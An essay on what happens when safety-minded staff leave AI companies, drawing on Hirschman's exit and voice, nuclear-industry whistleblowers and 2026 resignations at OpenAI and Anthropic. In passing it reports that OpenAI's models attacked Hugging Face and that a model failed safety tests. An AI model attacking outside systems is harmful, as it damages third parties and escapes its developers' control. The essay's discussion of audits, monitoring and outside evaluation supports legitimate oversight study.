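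The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors measure. If they check only whether a company has followed its own framework, a company with weak rules can pass easily, and Anthropic would have made its own audit easier by dropping its promise to pause. Common minimum standards would remove the advantage of having weak rules, but they are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors also need to be independent. Anthropic requires that its outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company and do not depend on it for their income. The accord would be stronger if every auditor had to meet the same test.

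An auditor with full access could have examined Anthropic's claim in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, or OpenAI's claim that it was ready to resume training in October. Outsiders had only the companies' own reports. But an auditor appointed under a voluntary accord could not order a pause, and a company could still go ahead after a bad report unless a customer, an investor or a government made it stop.

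## What happens when the worried leave

A company's staff know which tests it cut short long before an outside auditor arrives, so they can object at once and in detail. After a dispute over the company's mission, however, many of the people inclined to object no longer work there.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain.

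The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how Hirschman explained why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from lorries. Businesses shipping cargo had the most reason to complain, but they had switched to lorries. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the managers did not care much about the lost income. Hirschman expected something similar in public schools if the most demanding parents moved their children to private ones. Their departure might prod the administrators, but losing their complaints would probably do more harm.

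When founders split, the people most troubled by a laboratory's habits are often the first to go, so the laboratory loses its critics and becomes less careful. A few departures could be enough. Suppose a laboratory postpones a launch whenever three of its ten senior researchers object, and four usually do. If two of those four resign and their replacements see no problem, the launch goes ahead, even though the other eight researchers have not changed their views.

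The opposite prediction is that a public departure forces reform. A well-known researcher who resigns in protest embarrasses the leaders, makes hiring harder and attracts journalists and regulators. Losing customers barely affected the railway managers because the state paid the bills, but an AI company competes for a small number of researchers and is hurt when they leave.

A nearby breakaway could strengthen or weaken the influence of worried staff who stay. Staff who could easily get a job at a rival are harder to ignore, and Hirschman thought the threat of exit can strengthen voice. But according to Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a summary of his book, people who can leave easily get less practice at complaining well. Organisations that are easy to leave also seem better able to resist internal democracy, because their leaders can tell anyone who is unhappy to go.

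Hirschman also noticed that some harms still affect people after they leave. A family that moves its child to a private school still lives in a town with bad public schools. A researcher who resigns from a laboratory for fear of a catastrophe would still suffer if it happened. Unlike a customer who stops buying a product and forgets about it, such a person is choosing whether to speak from inside or outside.

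### How parent organisations fare

Most research on parent firms measures whether they survive, as the studies of car makers did. *A Good Riddance?* (McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee, 2009) instead compares the technological performance of hard disk drive firms whose employees had left to start new ventures with that of firms that had no such spin-offs. It also takes account of how technologically advanced each spin-off was and how long ago it was formed.

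*A Good Riddance?* found that, on average, having a spin-off was associated with better technological performance by the parent firm. The parents of advanced, successful spin-offs did worse at first, but over time they overtook firms that had lost nobody. Both the early damage and the later gain were larger when the spin-off was more successful. McKendrick and his colleagues think a departure can break a firm's old habits and let it adjust to a changed market. They also think a successful spin-off attracts ambitious recruits to the parent, because they see it as a good place to learn before starting a company.

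Good firms produce more spin-offs, which may explain part of the parent firms' later gain. Better disk drives are also not necessarily safer. If the people who left were the ones resisting the market, the change that improved the firm's technology could be one a safety critic would call a decline. A parent firm could therefore recover completely by this measure while taking less care.

### OpenAI after its departures

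OpenAI has lost safety staff repeatedly, so it is a better test of the two predictions than a company that split once.

| Date | Departure | What OpenAI did with its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Dario Amodei and colleagues, to start Anthropic | Hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead alignment research |
| July 2023 | | Set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured |
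| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike | Dissolved that team, moved its work to other groups and created a safety committee of the board |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, who advised on readiness for AGI | Disbanded Brundage's team |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Put the safety teams under a research executive |
| Around October 2026 | David Robinson, and three researchers it dismissed | Said it was working more with outside testers |

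OpenAI still had safety researchers after the first departures. Leike's group helped train GPT-3 to follow instructions using people's ratings of its answers. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after its staff and more than 50 outside experts had tested it. OpenAI might have done more if Amodei's group had stayed, but its safety work did not collapse. Training the model to follow instructions also made the product much easier to sell, so a company has a commercial reason to keep doing this kind of safety work after a split.

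The 2024 departures look more like Hirschman's railways. When Leike left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the superalignment team's requests for computing power. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, estimated that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI, and the drop included some people the company had reassigned.

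Safety standards may have started to decline before anyone left. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date, and the launch came a day before Sutskever and Leike announced their departures. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months now had days. Commercial pressure could have caused both the hurried tests and the resignations. In that case, departures are a symptom of falling standards, and it is much harder to establish whether they also speed up the decline.

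The public departures of 2024 did lead to some reforms. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, at the risk of losing a fortune in shares. After the news site Vox exposed these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them, so people who left later could speak more freely. In September 2024 Altman left the company's new safety committee, which gained the power to delay releases. The quiet exit of 2020 had led to no comparable reforms, which suggests that publicity mattered more than the loss of staff.

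These reforms did not keep the safety organisation stable. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the July 2026 reorganisation as the second in less than two years to place safety under a research leader. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI then disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that OpenAI had assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, but it remains disputed whether any one team still assesses all the dangers together.

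OpenAI also rebuilt, hiring Tomek Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour by AI systems. Jasmine Wang returned in 2025 after leading a team at the British government's AI security institute, and helped run the programme that drafts safety cases. People thus moved to the parent company from the breakaway and from outside critics, whereas the railways in Hirschman's account did not win back their lost customers. In the autumn, OpenAI paused some training. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's safety tests.

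Then OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The reported reason was mishandling sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, the three denied leaking to the press and said they had stayed within the rules as they then stood. Korbak's and Balesni's jobs had required talking to outsiders. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable.

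The three have an obvious interest in this account, and OpenAI may know things they left out. Their more important claim concerns the people who stayed: if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, everyone has to guess where the line is. If so, the company's internal critics may stop speaking up even if none of them leave. The only evidence for this fear is the letter, which was addressed first to the committee OpenAI set up after the 2024 departures.

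OpenAI's record does not support the simple form of either prediction. The company replaced its safety staff each time, but the new people rarely stayed long or worked in a stable organisation. After three and a half years there, Robinson described himself as one of its longest-serving employees. If a safety culture spreads mainly by example, as Schein argued, such turnover could weaken it even as the number of safety researchers grows. OpenOffice fared worse because it could not replace the developers it lost.

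### Nuclear scientists who left without building a rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not learn from his decision. He is usually described as the only scientist to have left the project on grounds of conscience. His exit had no visible effect on Los Alamos, which tested a bomb seven months later.

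Rotblat had more influence later. He moved into medical physics, and in 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped bring 22 scientists from ten countries to Pugwash, a village in Canada. They came as private individuals, but many participants in this and later meetings had influence with their governments, including the Soviet one.

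At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed earthquake detectors that could monitor a ban on nuclear tests without foreign inspectors on site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea, but the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow alongside the detectors. The treaty they signed in 1963 ended most radioactive fallout from testing but left underground tests legal, and the arms race continued. Governments had been discussing a ban for years, and Pugwash was only one influence on the treaty. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

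The Union of Concerned Scientists, which staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started in 1969, had a more direct effect on safety rules. Most of its founders were outside critics who kept their university jobs. In 1971 they attacked the government's assurances about emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests, most of the water had escaped before reaching the core.

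The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, held more than a year of public hearings. Some engineers from its own laboratories testified that they shared the critics' doubts. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened its rules, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for fuel casings in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and requiring more cautious calculations. It refused to stop licensing plants, and the critics thought the new rules were too weak. But the outsiders had forced a hearing where insiders had to answer questions in public, which neither group had managed alone.

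On 2 February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California. They had worked at the company for more than 50 years combined. Bridenbaugh had been reviewing an early type of containment, the structure meant to hold in radiation after an accident, and concluded that its designers had overlooked some of the forces an accident would create. He wanted the plants that used it to shut down until engineers had checked them. The three took their case to Congress and set up a consulting firm that advised governments and critics of nuclear power. Robert Pollard, who managed safety reviews for the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, resigned publicly the same month and joined the Union of Concerned Scientists.

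The commission answered that it already knew of the problems and saw no need to close the plants. It later required owners to strengthen that type of containment, but work on the problem had begun before the resignations. In June 1976 California's voters rejected, by about two to one, a measure to restrict nuclear power that the engineers supported. Just before the vote, partly to keep the measure from passing, the legislature had barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The critics of gene cloning also had mixed results that year, persuading the city of Cambridge but not Congress.

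In 1978 Congress made it illegal for nuclear employers to punish workers who reported safety violations, which made speaking up less risky for those who stayed. The largest changes came only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the government and the industry overhauled operator training and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. The resignations did not cause these reforms. Their main contribution may have been a group of experts who no longer depended on the industry and could explain an accident when one happened.

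### The resignations of 2026

Anthropic had mostly escaped public criticism from people who quit AI companies until Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

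If Coxon is right, the breakaway's founders succeeded in creating a culture in which people worry about the danger, but the worry did not slow them down. In the nuclear advisers' terms, Coxon was saying that Anthropic gave the danger attention but not priority. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

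Coxon's exit prompted people who stayed to speak up, which is not what one would expect from Hirschman's argument. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both were still employees, so they spoke with inside knowledge that people gradually lose after leaving.

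Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the resignation drew so much attention because of its timing. Other researchers had quit with similar warnings, but few people outside the field had noticed. By September the public had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and about AI solving famous mathematical problems, and was ready to listen. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies had already signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The resignation therefore contributed somewhat to the attention but much less to the calls to slow down. The week of the resignation, OpenAI told reporters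 that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Robinson resigned in October over how OpenAI worked day to day. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing the problems, and that this approach guarantees failures that grow with the systems' abilities. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

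Robinson's remedy was to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving the live monitoring of its models and making sure they did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson knew what OpenAI had published about its launches and what it had chosen to leave out, so his judgement deserves weight. But he praised his former colleagues' intentions and work, and outsiders will find an essay about culture harder to check than a claim that a particular test did not take place.

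### The call to leave and the case for staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, asked his former trainees to consider quitting frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model, so it was not slowing the race enough. He rejected each company's claim that it must win because only it would use the technology morally. He also admitted that he had ignored warnings for years to keep doing work he loved, and suggested that his readers might be doing the same.

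Bengio conceded that leaving has a drawback, because people inside have far more information and resources than the public. He also had somewhere for those who left to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His appeal was partly an attempt to recruit, though a non-profit has less to gain from recruiting than a company would.

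People usually justify staying by arguing that someone less careful would take the job. How good this reason is depends on the job. If Coxon's successor is equally good at pretraining, Anthropic builds its models at the same speed, and Coxon loses only a salary and the ability to see what happens inside the company. A safety researcher's departure matters more, because the successor may be worse at finding problems or less willing to report them. Bengio's appeal will also be most persuasive to people who already care about safety. If only they leave, the companies keep the staff who speed up development and lose those who might slow it down, as in Hirschman's first prediction.

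Suppose ten safety researchers together reduce a company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 12% to 10%, so each contributes 0.2 percentage points. If one leaves and the replacement is half as effective, the risk rises by 0.1 points. The field becomes safer only if the person who left does outside work that lowers the risk at each of five companies by more than about 0.02 points. A successful campaigner or auditor could plausibly do this, but most resignations go unnoticed and achieve less, and nobody can measure such small changes.

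The calculation also assumes that the researcher's work inside the company has an effect. Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable, "put their head down" and tried to make their own part safe. When people who have stopped objecting leave, the company loses little criticism. Staff who sign petitions, halt releases or show outsiders where to look give up more influence by leaving. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and the company would lose a lot of criticism if they left.

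Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explained that politicians would not restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. METR grew out of a group led by Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, that tested GPT-4 before its release.

### Competing, criticising and staying

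The three choices affect a field differently.

| Choice | Number of developers | Care taken by the parent | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave to compete | Up to one more | Loses critics, but may copy the breakaway's precautions | Full at the new organisation, out of date about the parent |
| Leave to criticise | Unchanged | Loses critics, but may reform under public pressure | What the leaver remembers, less useful each year |
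| Stay | Unchanged | Keeps critics, if they speak and managers listen | Full, but the person cannot freely share it |

Leaving to compete is the only choice that adds a team to the race, and the only one that can show a precaution working in a product that sells. It also gives people who leave later a place to continue their work. Leike and John Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and could do similar work there, so neither had to choose between silence and a public campaign. But OpenAI lost two senior people who might otherwise have stayed and argued.

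LawZero does not fit neatly into the table because its staff would leave the big companies both to criticise the race and to build AI. If its systems became as capable as the companies' own, LawZero would be another developer, and its founder's assurance that it is running a different race would resemble what Anthropic's founders said in 2021.

Critics who left had the most effect when someone still inside could answer or confirm them. The AEC's own engineers testified at the cooling hearings, Pugwash worked because its members could talk to governments, and Coxon had Hubinger and Marks on the inside. Outside evaluators such as METR need the same help, and so far the companies decide how much they get. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. A few weeks later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to break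 that promise.
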